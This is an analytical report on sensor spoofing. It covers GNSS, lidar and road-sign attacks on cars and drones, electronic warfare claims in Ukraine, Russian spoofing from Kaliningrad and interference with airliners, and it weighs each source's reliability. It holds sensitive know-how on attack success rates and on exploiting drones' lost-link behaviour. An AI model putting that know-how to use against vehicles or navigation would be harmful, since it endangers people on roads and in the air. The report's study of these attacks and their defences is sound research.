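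Researchers now have better records of spoofing in practice than they did when the drone and yacht tests were done. In *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) fed a simulated drone the kinds of false tracks that receivers around the world now report, most commonly circles. Some patterns made the drone crash without anyone having to steer it. Adding a source of heading that didn't depend on satellites helped to prevent these crashes.

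### Altered road signs and commercial cars

Researchers have known for years that a few stickers on a road sign can make image-recognition software miss it. Most early demonstrations used academic software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the published methods on commercial cars, and most of the effect disappeared.

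The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the US, and drove them at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They tested with a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They reproduced three methods of hiding signs from published papers, prepared each with two different recognition models, and tried the results on every sign that each car could read. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

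All the cars read the unaltered signs correctly every time, and in 28 of the 30 combinations they also read the altered ones correctly every time. In the other two, which both involved the same car and the stop sign, the altered sign fooled the car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' tests on software the signs weren't designed for. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

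Part of the explanation may be that the cars store the signs they have read. When the team showed a sign for one second, hid it and waited a minute, three of the four cars still registered it when they drove past the spot. Because a single correct reading is enough, an alteration meant to hide a sign must prevent one throughout the car's approach. If a car gets ten independent chances to read a sign and the alteration has a 90 per cent chance of preventing each reading, the sign stays hidden only 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Wang and colleagues found that attack success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent under the usual measure could fall to 6.6 per cent or less once they accounted for stored readings.

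Memory can't fully explain the results, though, because the one car without it wasn't fooled by any altered stop sign, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The cars' recognition software, which the manufacturers keep secret, presumably differs too.

Storing readings also makes a fake sign more dangerous, because one false reading is enough to make the car register a sign that isn't there. If a fake has a 10 per cent chance of success at each reading, a car with the same ten chances to read it would register it on 65 per cent of approaches. Wang and colleagues worked this out in theory but tested only hidden signs on the four cars, so the low success rate they found doesn't show that fake signs would rarely work.

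The experiment also measured what the car displayed to its driver. It did not test whether a car would run a stop sign. A driver watching the road can still see a stop sign with stickers on it. At normal speeds the car would have less time to read the sign, which might help the attacker.

### Missing pedestrians and walls that aren't there

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a cloud of points showing where objects are. Driverless taxis rely heavily on lidar. A false laser signal can add points that make an object appear where there is none, or disrupt the real returns so that an object disappears from the cloud.

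Until recently researchers had tested lidar spoofing only at short range, with the target standing still or moving at walking pace. In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported tests at up to 60 km/h in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at a security conference. They rented a private road and mounted a lidar on a car with a human driver. A person stood near the roadside, out of the car's path, and the team tried to keep the lidar's detection software from finding that person as the car approached.

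Their attack on one recent lidar succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time, at every speed they tried, until the car was 20 m away. They give 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. A car at that speed travels 17 m every second, so a system that first detected a pedestrian at 20 m would have to brake immediately to stop in time.

A second lidar tags its own pulses so that it can tell them from those of other lidars. The attack still succeeded every time beyond 40 m at 60 km/h, but the rate fell to 87 per cent at 30 to 40 m and to 50 per cent at 20 to 30 m. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their own equipment. But their table also shows that, with no attack, the software detected the pedestrian only 49 per cent of the time at 20 to 30 m, so the 50 per cent success rate is no evidence that the attack had any effect at that distance. The attack had a clear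 effect at 50 to 70 m, where the software always detected the pedestrian without interference and never did with it.

A person was driving in those tests, so they show what the lidar missed but not what a self-driving car would have done. To test that, the team used a small self-driving development vehicle with an older lidar, running the open-source driving program Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Under attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it at no more than 5 km/h. In another run, at up to 15 km/h, the team created a false wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there until the attack ended.

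Sato and colleagues think the same thing would probably happen at higher speeds. They may be right, but they demonstrated the attack at high speed and the loss of control on different vehicles. They did not test any commercial driverless taxis, and they acknowledge that operators such as Waymo may have their own defences. They informed companies that use lidar before publishing.

Electromagnetic interference can disturb a lidar, as lasers can. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) tested this on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h, with the attacking car always within 4 m. It reports that the attack hid a nearby car in 87.2 per cent of lidar frames (436 of 500) when the attacking car followed the vehicle at a similar speed, and in 83.5 per cent (167 of 200) when the angle between the two kept changing. Each trial had 100 frames, so these percentages rest on about seven trials and are less precise than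 their decimal places suggest.

Some robots also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each new scan to a map they are building. False points in a scan can then shift the robot's computed position, as false satellite signals do. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets and indoor spaces, because the software could still match enough of the real surroundings. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the attack work there as well. They also built a defence that compares the movement calculated from lidar with readings from the robot's motion sensors. It detected the false data accurately and reduced the resulting position error.

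### Proving where a satellite signal comes from

Civil GPS had no protection against forgery when Humphreys testified in 2012. He compared its signals to Monopoly money, which has a detailed design that anyone can copy. The obvious remedy is authentication, in which a satellite adds a cryptographic code that only its operator can produce, and the receiver checks it. Anyone can still use the signal, unlike the encrypted military signal.

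Europe has gone furthest in authenticating satellite navigation signals. The European Commission declared Galileo's free authentication service operational in July 2025. The service protects the navigation message, which gives the satellites' positions, but older receivers that can't check the authentication are as easy to deceive as before. The American work was still experimental at that point. In August 2025 the US launched NTS-3, a trial satellite separate from the GPS service, whose tasks included testing authenticated signals.

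Authentication is weaker for satellite navigation than for an email or a bank payment. A receiver computes its position from when each signal arrives, and a valid code on the message doesn't prove that the signal arrived at the right time. Humphreys told Congress that authentication could therefore give only a probability that a signal was genuine. Authentication also doesn't protect against jamming.

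Under the American proposals of 2012, a receiver working alone might also wait up to five minutes between checks on the navigation signals from any one satellite, whereas aviation needs a warning within two seconds. A drone could get the necessary keys faster over its command link, but then an adversary who had compromised that link could undermine the checks as well.

A receiver with two or more antennas can detect false satellite signals by comparing how each signal reaches the different antennas. Real signals arrive from many points across the sky, while false ones from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction. Some antenna systems also suppress whatever arrives from the suspicious direction, which helps against jamming too. Bhatti and Humphreys recommended the two-antenna approach for ships, where size and cost matter less than on a small drone. The war in Ukraine has since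 driven the development of both better antennas and stronger interference, each in response to the other.

A third group at the White Sands trials, from Cornell University, tested a spoofing detector that needed only one antenna. According to Humphreys, it caught every spoofing attempt on which they used it, without a false alarm. He expected receivers with the detector to cost several times as much as ordinary ones, and their availability was uncertain.

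Cheaper defenses would also have helped. The false signals at White Sands were much stronger than the real ones, and Humphreys said that a simple sensor for received power would readily have detected them. Such a sensor misses false signals that are only slightly stronger than the real ones. Receivers that use several satellite systems, such as GPS and its Russian counterpart, force an attacker to imitate all of them at once, but Humphreys considered this only an incremental improvement because the additional signals were no harder to forge.

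### Why sensors can agree and still be wrong

Cross-checking helps because two unrelated sensors are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of deceiving each of two independent sensors, the chance of deceiving both is 0.01 per cent. If one cause deceives both, the chance is still 1 per cent and the second sensor adds no protection. Even if only a tenth of successful deceptions affect both sensors, the chance is about 0.1 per cent, ten times higher than if they were independent. These figures also understate the risk, because an adversary will look for weaknesses the sensors share rather than pick a method at random.

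In 1995 the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after the cable to its GPS antenna came loose and nobody noticed. Bhatti and Humphreys write that spare GPS units then became standard equipment, but a false signal reaches the spare too. The positions that other ships broadcast by radio are no better as a check, because they also come from satellite navigation. Radar is more independent, and a crew could compare its echoes with the coastline on the chart. But tides, coarse charts and measurement errors often make the two match poorly even in normal conditions, so many crews don't trust the comparison.

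Calibration can also make sensors less independent. Motion sensors can provide a check on GPS, but aircraft and ships use GPS to correct the sensors' drift. Humphreys warned Congress that both the autopilot and the pilots may therefore miss a false position that builds up gradually, because the false signal has been adjusting the sensors that should expose it. He estimated that high-quality motion sensors might limit an attacker to about a fifth of the false acceleration that would go unnoticed on a small drone, provided that the software checks for it.

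An attacker can fool a camera and a lidar together by altering the scene they both observe, even though the two sensors work on different principles. *Beyond Crash* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving software, cites experiments in which physical changes to the surroundings produced matching errors in both sensors, and others in which the false lidar points were compatible with the camera image. Software that compares the two sensors then detects no conflict.

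Designers also have to decide what the vehicle should do when its sensors disagree. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which studies how mirrors can create or remove objects in lidar data, notes that many defences treat a disagreement as a sign of attack. But harmless disagreements are common in ordinary traffic, because cameras work poorly in the dark and their view can be blocked. Suppose a car meets one harmless disagreement an hour and one deliberate attack in 100,000 hours. An alarm that went off at every disagreement would give 100,000 false alarms for every real attack, and operators would switch it off.

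An attacker can exploit the software whichever sensor it favours. If either sensor alone can make the car brake, a false lidar object can stop it in traffic. If both must agree, hiding an object from one of them is enough to make the car drive on. Most designers would reasonably choose to brake, since an unnecessary stop is usually less harmful than a collision. But stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, and the false wall in Sato and colleagues' test exploited this preference for braking.

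Manufacturers' use of these defences varies a good deal in 2026. Driverless taxis carry several kinds of sensor and compare their readings, though their operators don't publish how. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or tag them, as the second lidar in the road test did. Manufacturers introduced both features to keep lidars from interfering with one another, so any protection against attackers is a by-product. Stronger tagging would either need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or shorten the sensor's range. The motion-sensor check that Nagata and colleagues built uses parts that most robots already have, but it is still a research result.

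Sato and colleagues urge manufacturers to add a check for whether the lidar is working. The attack that made the pedestrian vanish left a distinctive random pattern in the data, which they think software could detect fairly easily. They write that slowing down would probably help, but that the right way for the car to recover depends on the situation and remains an open problem.

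## The wartime record in and around Ukraine

The White Sands and yacht experiments involved only a handful of targets, whose owners had consented. Russia launches thousands of drones a month at Ukraine, and Ukrainian crews try to send them off course, so the war provides the best evidence of what interference does at scale. That evidence is partisan, because almost every figure comes from an army at war, a government that backs one side, or a company that sells equipment to that side.

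### Pokrova and the missing Shaheds

Russia's best-known long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russian factories now build as the Geran-2. It flies to a set of coordinates and explodes there. One of Ukraine's defences is an electronic warfare system called Pokrova. Terzi and Khomovska, who studied the country's air defences for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian think tank, write that Pokrova relies on spoofing satellite navigation over a large area.

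On the night of 1 December 2024, Russia launched 110 Shaheds and decoys. Ukraine said it had shot down 52, and it listed another 50 as "lost", meaning they neither reached a target nor were shot down. Vakulina's *Lost and spoofed* compares this with an attack two months earlier.

| Attack | Launched | Shot down | Listed as lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 (74%) | 23 (22%) | 4 |
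| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 (47%) | 50 (45%) | 8 |

The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, attributed the rise in losses to Ukrainian interference. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies thought Pokrova had probably improved. Both institutions sympathise with Ukraine and were interpreting Ukrainian figures. The share of drones lost doubled, but the combined share shot down or lost hardly changed, from 96 per cent in October to 93 per cent in December. If interference caused the extra losses, it seems to have saved Ukraine ammunition on these two nights without stopping a larger share of the drones.

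Counts from Belarus are useful because they come from outside the Ukrainian air force. The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group hostile to the government in Minsk, told Vakulina that 9 Russian drones entered Belarusian airspace in July 2024. The number rose every month after that, reaching 151 in November. Belarus sometimes sent up fighter jets in response, and the authorities detained a homeowner whose security camera had filmed one of the drones crashing. Belarus is a Russian ally, so it is unlikely to have staged any of this to make Ukraine look good.

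Even so, Belarus accounts for only a small part of the losses. President Zelensky said that Russia launched over 2,500 Shahed-type drones that November. If Ukraine lost track of 22 to 45 per cent of them, as on the two nights above, that would be roughly 550 to 1,100 drones, several times the number that crossed into Belarus. The rest presumably came down in Ukraine or went back to Russia. The Hajun Project also thinks it missed some crashes.

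Hardie suggested that drones ended up in Belarus instead of turning back to Russia because a spoofer pulls a drone off its route gradually and avoids a sudden reversal. Ukrainians posted screenshots of map apps that placed them in Russia or Belarus, and the General Staff warned that its defences could disrupt the clocks and location readings on phones. These reports are good evidence that Ukraine was spoofing over a wide area, though they can't show what happened to any particular drone.

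### What the air force counts as lost

The Ukrainian air force lists a drone as lost when it disappears from its operators' radar screens. Yurii Ihnat, an air force spokesman, said this usually meant that the drone had run out of fuel or that interference had brought it down. Euromaidan Press' *Russian Armed Forces increasingly deploy unidentified drones alongside Shaheds* also reports him saying that every aircraft appears as a dot on the monitor and can be identified only from its wreckage. His colleague Ilia Yevlash said bad workmanship was another possible cause, according to Obozrevatel's *Locationally lost drone* (2024).

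Interference by itself therefore stopped at most 45 per cent on that night in December, and the true figure may be much lower. The 45 per cent may also leave out drones that interference helped to stop, because a drone that went off course before a machine gun brought it down would count as shot down.

Russia also launches cheap decoy drones to use up Ukrainian ammunition, and these distort the count further because they look like Shaheds on radar. Ihnat described a night on which Ukraine shot down three Shaheds and lost track of ten other drones (Romanenko (2024), *Russians increasingly deploy unidentified drones alongside Shaheds, Air Force reports*). He thought it very likely that the ten were types other than Shaheds, which interference often brings down harmlessly. By February 2025 he said decoys made up half of all launches (Romanenko (2025), *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of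 Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin (2026)) gives a total of 5,131 launches for that month, about 40 per cent of them decoys.

A calculation with invented loss rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the 110 drones in the December 2024 attack were decoys, and Ukraine lost track of 70 per cent of the decoys but only 20 per cent of the armed Shaheds. That would be about 39 decoys and 11 Shaheds, a total of about 50, the number Ukraine reported. The overall loss rate would still be 45 per cent, although four out of five armed drones had flown on. Nobody has published the real split for that night, so the 45 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well interference protects a target from a drone with a full warhead.

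Operators can't immediately tell a decoy from a Shahed, however, and some decoys carry small explosive charges, Ihnat said in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Air Force warns of threat from decoy drones*. Sending a decoy off course early therefore helps Ukraine, because gunners may otherwise use ammunition on it.

The air force has also changed how it tracks drones. Its deputy commander, Pavlo Yelizarov, admitted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026) that drones could previously "drop out" of the statistics if they passed through a region without hitting it. He said regional commanders were relieved to see them go. The air force now follows every drone along its whole route. This should make the newer figures more accurate, but it also means that differences between the 2024 and 2026 figures partly reflect the change in tracking.

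### The figures for 2026

Most of Ukraine's figures for 2026 concern drones that its forces physically hit. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports more than 35,000 hits on Shahed-type drones between January and late October, each with a video checked by a government-backed technology body. The ministry has an interest in reporting a high total, but a video of a hit is better evidence than a drone disappearing from radar. Claims about interference rarely come with comparable evidence.

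During the summer Russia began to use faster, jet-powered drones in large numbers. It launched around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), and the share of drones that Ukraine intercepted fell. In early October, *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that the jet drones were getting past nearly half of Ukraine's air defences.

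The rate has since improved. In the last full week of November, Ukraine's General Staff said it had shot down 77 per cent of the jet drones and "neutralized" 91 per cent of the others. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that this left 255 jet drones and about 70 others. The two percentages may not be comparable, because "neutralized" can include drones that interference sent astray and "shot down" presumably doesn't. Some of the 255 jet drones may therefore also have missed their targets.

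On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones. He called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation" for the air defence forces (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The admission is fairly convincing because an army usually has more reason to hide a weakness than to invent one, although a commander who wants more equipment may also stress the drones that still get through.

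None of these percentages isolates the effect of interference. The most recent figures that isolate it come from the people who build and operate another system, Lima.

### Lima and the missiles

Lima is a network of transmitters on masts across Ukraine that jams and spoofs satellite navigation. The Ukrainian company Cascade Systems makes it, and a military unit called Night Watch operates it. Most of the public claims about Lima come from one officer, call sign "Alchemist", who commands the unit and helped develop the system. Melkozerova (2026), in *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles*, reports that Cascade spent more than $2 million of its own money before winning state contracts in late 2025. The company has supplied over 400 stations, and the military began using them in July 2024.

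In Trench Art's interview, *Ukrainians Built a Jammer That Tells Russian Drones They're In Peru*, Alchemist says that he has no commercial motive and that buyers should have no incentive to inflate reports. He also says that Lima costs a third as much as its closest competitor and is ten times as effective. He may be sincere, but people selling a product also make claims like these.

In May 2026 Cascade said that Lima had jammed 20,500 Shaheds in 18 months. In November the claim was more than 10,000 attack drones in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Сбились с курса на 12 000 км* (2026), the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's summary of a New York Times report. If Russia kept launching drones at the rate Anokhin gives for December 2025, that would be about two-thirds of the drones it launched that quarter.

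A share that high is easier to believe if other units claimed many of the same drones. One of Night Watch's commanders told Shulman (2026), in *Як «Ліма» збиває ракети з курсу* ("How Lima knocks missiles off course"), that Lima's crews judge success by whether drones change course when they step up the interference, because they don't see a target explode. The drones wander or circle until they run out of fuel or somebody shoots them down. A drone that Lima confuses and an interceptor destroys could therefore appear in both tallies, so the two numbers shouldn't be added together. Lima may well deserve part of the credit for such a drone, because a circling drone is presumably an easier target.

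Missiles are harder to disrupt because they can steer by their motion sensors when they lose satellite signals. Melkozerova puts the resulting error at about 2 km for every 100 km of flight, so a missile without a satellite fix for its last 50 km would miss by around 1 km. This roughly matches Alchemist's account of the Iskander, a Russian ballistic missile. He says it used to land within 10 m of its target but has missed by 100 m to more than 1 km in recent attacks.

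His boldest claim, in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026), is that only one of 59 Kinzhals landed once Lima was in place. The Kinzhal is a hypersonic missile that Russia launches from aircraft. The newspaper comments that the claim "seems too good to be true". Maksym Skoretskyi, the head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, confirmed the number, but he is responsible for this branch and may have been relying on the same data. The air force's tally is better support because the air force doesn't make Lima. It recorded a sharp fall in Kinzhal attacks in the months before the article, and only one missile seemed to have got through.

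Even so, attribution is difficult. Ukraine's American-made Patriot systems also shoot down Kinzhals, and fewer attacks could mean that Russia fired fewer missiles. The tally also changed. In November it stood at 62 Kinzhals, of which 33 had broken up in flight and the rest had gone off course, whereas in the earlier version one had landed.

The evidence for the reports about ballistic missiles is weaker. In an account published by The Wall Street Journal on 6 October 2026, Night Watch soldiers said that Lima had diverted two missiles from a government building in Kyiv early in the year and that both had fallen into the Dnipro river. NV's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026) repeats the newspaper's observation that phones across Kyiv showed their location as Peru during the attack. The system's developers chose that false location to match its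 name. The phone locations are good evidence that someone was spoofing at the time, but they can't establish why the missiles missed.

Several Ukrainian outlets carried the story, but h.ua's *«Ліма» відхилила дві російські балістичні ракети від об'єкта в Києві* (2026), a digest of the coverage, notes that they all repackaged the same article, so they add no confirmation. The Journal asked Ukrainian and Western air defence experts, and several agreed that systems like Lima can disrupt ballistic attacks, though they said Lima could not replace Patriot. Their agreement supports the method in general but not the claim that Lima diverted these two missiles.

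The Journal also noted that Russian ballistic missiles had repeatedly broken through Kyiv's defences during the year. *Ukraine needs help against Russian missiles now. What more can allies do?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, says that Ukraine failed to shoot down any ballistic missiles in some recent attacks. Lima makes missiles miss rather than shooting them down, so this doesn't contradict the claims for it. But if Lima could reliably keep ballistic missiles away from Kyiv, they would not have kept breaking through.

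The New York Times report that 24 Канал summarises even credits Lima with diverting two Oreshniks, Russia's newest heavy ballistic missiles, on 24 May 2026. One came down by some garages near Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, and the other broke up over the Russian-occupied part of Donetsk region. The second case is less convincing because Russia had aimed both missiles at Kyiv region, hundreds of kilometres from Donetsk. An ordinary malfunction would explain such an early failure at least as well as Lima would. It is impossible to say how far the first missile missed without knowing where in Kyiv region Russia was aiming.

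RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026), a post by the RNT Foundation, recommends the Times article but warns that reporters sometimes misunderstand navigation and that governments at war sometimes spread misinformation. The foundation was also surprised that such advanced weapons still depended on satellites, since Russia has much stronger navigation signals from ground stations. (It campaigns for that kind of backup, so it has its own reason to dwell on the point.)

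The evidence that Lima disturbs drones and makes some missiles less accurate is fairly good, because it includes phone readings, wreckage in empty fields and the air force's tally. The near-perfect scores are much less certain. A fair test would compare how far missiles miss with Lima on and with it off, and neither Cascade nor the army appears to have published such a comparison.

Skoretskyi told Melkozerova that a jammed drone or missile still falls and hits something, and that an intact weapon does more damage on the ground than the debris of one that exploded in the air. A miss of a few hundred metres may protect a power station as well as an interception would, but in the middle of a city it may only change which building the missile hits. According to h.ua, an officer who credited Lima with suppressing 70 to 95 per cent of radio-controlled drones in his sector acknowledged that it also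 sometimes disrupts Ukrainian ones.

### The antenna race

Russia has mainly responded to spoofing with better antennas, which combine several small elements to identify false signals by their direction and suppress them. An antenna with more elements can handle more sources of interference at once, so each side has an incentive to keep adding equipment.

According to the Journal, the Ukrainian military discovered in late 2024 that Russia had begun fitting Chinese antennas of this type to its drones and missiles. Melkozerova writes that in early 2025 upgraded antennas made Ukraine's existing systems ineffective, including the first versions of Lima. The 45 per cent figure from December 2024, even if accurate at the time, was therefore out of date within months.

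Lima's developers say they needed three months to build a version that could defeat the new antennas. Ukraine deployed it to protect Kyiv in August 2025. Russia increased the number of elements in its antennas from 4 to 8, then 16, and now reportedly 32. Alchemist told Shulman that the jet-powered drones have 34. He also says that the current Lima works against the latest antennas, and Skoretskyi says it works against those with 16 and 32 elements.

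The antennas are stronger evidence than most of the claims about diverted weapons. Ukraine recovers them from wreckage and can count the elements, although the published counts still come from Ukrainian officers. Russia would hardly pay for eight times as many elements if it weren't losing drones and missiles to interference. The increase doesn't show how many it was losing, but Russia has less reason than anyone to exaggerate Ukraine's success.

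Russia has also repeatedly improved the motion sensors on its Shaheds, and 24 Канал reports that interference over Kyiv made Russia change the radio channels for remotely steered Shaheds. In September 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's president warned that a new Russian navigation system was coming. Both armies have also started using drones that need no link at all.

Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". Terzi and Khomovska conclude that Ukraine should aim to keep lowering the success rate of Russian attacks over time, since complete protection is unattainable. Because a success rate describes one version of a defence against one version of a weapon, its date matters as much as the percentage.

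### Spoofing from Kaliningrad

Russia also broadcasts false satellite signals whose effects reach well into NATO territory. On 26 May 2026 Darius Kuliesius, the deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its exclave between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. He put their reach at up to 450 km but did not explain how his agency had measured it, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026).

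The Russian embassy in Vilnius did not immediately respond. Moscow has often denied interfering with navigation in Europe and calls such accusations a Western smear. Lithuania also has a stake in the dispute, because it supports Ukraine, borders Kaliningrad and wants its allies to take the threat seriously.

However, monitoring radio signals is the regulator's job, and anyone can see some of the effects. Kuliesius said that online bus timetables in Klaipėda, a Lithuanian port about 50 km from the border, stop working when the interference peaks, because they track the buses by GPS. The peaks tend to coincide with Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia, which suggests that Russia is at least partly trying to protect its own territory, rather than only harassing the Baltic states.

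The number of antennas is harder to assess from outside. Having twelve times as many also does not mean twelve times the effect, because some may cover new directions or replace older ones.

In the same month, Ukrainian drones caused several incidents in the Baltic states. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that one struck a Latvian oil depot on 7 May and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia, the first time an allied jet had destroyed a drone that officials believed to be Ukrainian. The next day a drone alert closed Vilnius airport and sent members of parliament into shelters.

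### Steered there, or only knocked off course?

Ukraine and Lithuania both blame Russian spoofing for these flights, but their supporters describe it in two ways that imply very different abilities. Livingstone writes both that Russia is using false signals to "steer" the drones into NATO airspace and that it has "thrown" them off course. Russia would have to choose where a drone went to steer it, but could throw it off course just by making it miscalculate its position.

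Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones* reports that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, says intelligence shows that Russia deliberately diverts drones towards the Baltic region and then exploits the incidents for propaganda. He may have good evidence, but Ukraine has not published it. Ukraine also has a strong reason to prefer this explanation, because it makes Russia responsible when a Ukrainian weapon explodes in an allied country.

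The technical evidence suggests that Russia is not steering individual drones. Guiding a drone precisely with false signals is much harder than crashing it, as Shepard and colleagues found at White Sands. Russia would have to track each small drone over hundreds of kilometres, much of that over NATO countries, and tailor the signals to it. The Lithuanians describe a broadcast that affects buses, phones and aircraft across the region at the same time. Such a broadcast gives a false position to every receiver that accepts it, and where a particular drone ends up depends on its route, software and other sensors.

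Geography also makes accidents likely. Ukraine's long-range drones fly north towards Russian refineries and ports, and some of their routes pass close to the Baltic states. Any large navigation error will put some of them across a border, regardless of where Russia wanted them to go. Ukraine's own spoofing sent 151 Russian drones into Belarus in a month, and Hardie explained that they veered off course gradually. Nobody seems to have claimed that Ukraine chose where each of them would land.

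The oil depot hit is the best argument for steering, because depots cover a tiny part of Latvia and a stray drone seems unlikely to hit one by chance. It is still weak evidence unless we know how many drones strayed and where the others fell. A drone that hits a depot makes international news, while one that falls in a forest may get only a brief mention in the local paper, so the known cases are not a fair sample.

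Russia probably meant to disrupt the drones, given the timing of the peaks. After several incidents it must also have known that some would come down in NATO countries, and it carried on. That is reckless, and it may suit Moscow well, but it doesn't require the ability to direct a drone to a chosen building. Recovered flight logs could settle whether Russia steered the drones. The case for steering would be strong if drones with different routes had all received false positions that led them to the same few sites, and weak if the drones were scattered along their routes.

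### Exploiting a lost link

Attackers can exploit a drone's lost-link procedure as well as its satellite navigation. The unit of a Ukrainian officer called "Secret" keeps some Russian drones circling by switching its jamming on and off. Because the unit controls when the link works, it can roughly control where a drone goes without sending it any commands.

Deliberate jamming is more worrying than a hill that happens to block the link, because an adversary who knows how a machine reacts to losing its signal can trigger that reaction and so crudely control the machine. Authentication gives no protection, because there is no forged message to reject. A manufacturer could instead let the drone keep flying when it loses the link, as some of the Russian drones do. The jamming unit could not then hold it in place, but the drone's own operator could not call it back during the jamming either.

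Secret says some drones have also accepted orders from his unit while it posed as their operator. For a time, the unit used one such order to disconnect drones from their real controller, which made them fall to the ground. Forged orders should be easier for Russia to guard against than a predictable fallback, because better authentication can block an impostor, whereas a drone that loses its link still needs some fallback.

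Secret says that after his unit set up its system, Russian drones began to fly around it, and his maps of their flight paths suggest the same. Longer routes use more fuel and bring fewer targets within range, so a jammer can protect an area without bringing down any drones. A count of lost drones would miss this effect. The maps can't show whether the diverted drones then hit somewhere else.

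## Interference with civil aircraft and ships, and how crews handled false warnings

False satellite signals meant for drones also reach any airliner or ship within range. In the summer of 2024 OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people who run international flights, brought together 950 pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and officials to study the problem. Its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) attributes almost all spoofing of civil aircraft to military units in or near conflict zones. The group found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civil aircraft. Airliners are still a good test of human oversight, because part of a pilot's job is to notice when the navigation system is wrong.

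### Counting interference

Most airliners constantly broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, which gets it only from satellite navigation. Anyone with a network of ground receivers can therefore see where satellite navigation is failing. When many aircraft in one area stop broadcasting good positions, someone is probably jamming the signals, whereas aircraft near Cyprus that all appear to be at Beirut airport are being spoofed. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, uses the broadcasts to map the share of flights losing satellite signals in each region, according to an August presentation from ICAO (2026), the UN's civil aviation agency.

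Analysts at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI used such data to estimate that spoofing affected 41,000 flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024, or about 1,280 a day. The estimate is rough, as OPSGROUP gives 1,500 a day for August, while The Wall Street Journal (2024), citing the same analysts, gave more than 1,100.

The count of 41,000 flights is also probably too low. Jamming often comes before spoofing and hides the aircraft's last true position, so the analysts could map only 17,000 of those flights. A flight whose false position drifts slowly away from the true one, like the position on the yacht's chart, would look much like an ordinary flight. OPSGROUP thinks the true number could be significantly higher.

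Ships broadcast their positions through a similar system, AIS. The tracking company Windward found that the average jump in ships' false positions was 6,300 km in early 2025, up from 600 km in late 2024, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. Jumps that large are easy to count, but an error of a few hundred metres is more likely to put a ship aground.

Airlines also share crew reports and the data that aircraft record automatically. Faqir (2025) presented both to an ICAO regional meeting on behalf of IATA, the airlines' trade association, in *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report*. The data cover January 2023 to September 2024.

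| What IATA counted | Events | Per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Interference that crews reported | 36,253 | 0.77 |
| Spoofing only, as crews reported it | 10,497 | 0.21 |
| GPS losses that aircraft recorded | 998,073 | 79.85 |
| Terrain warnings that crews reported | 8,896 | 0.19 |
| Terrain warnings that aircraft recorded while cruising | 15,023 | 1.20 |

Aircraft recorded GPS losses at about a hundred times the rate at which crews reported interference. The datasets cover different flights, and some losses may have been brief or had innocent causes, so this doesn't mean that crews reported only one event in a hundred. But crew reports clearly omit many events. Aircraft recorded terrain warnings in cruise alone at six times the rate at which crews reported them in any phase of flight, and pilots can hardly miss one.

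One comment to OPSGROUP read, "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting." A fall in reports may therefore mean that crews have got used to interference. MSCIO (2025), an EU naval centre that advises merchant ships, also cautioned captains against trusting a recent drop in its numbers, because a single outage in a small area can be dangerous.

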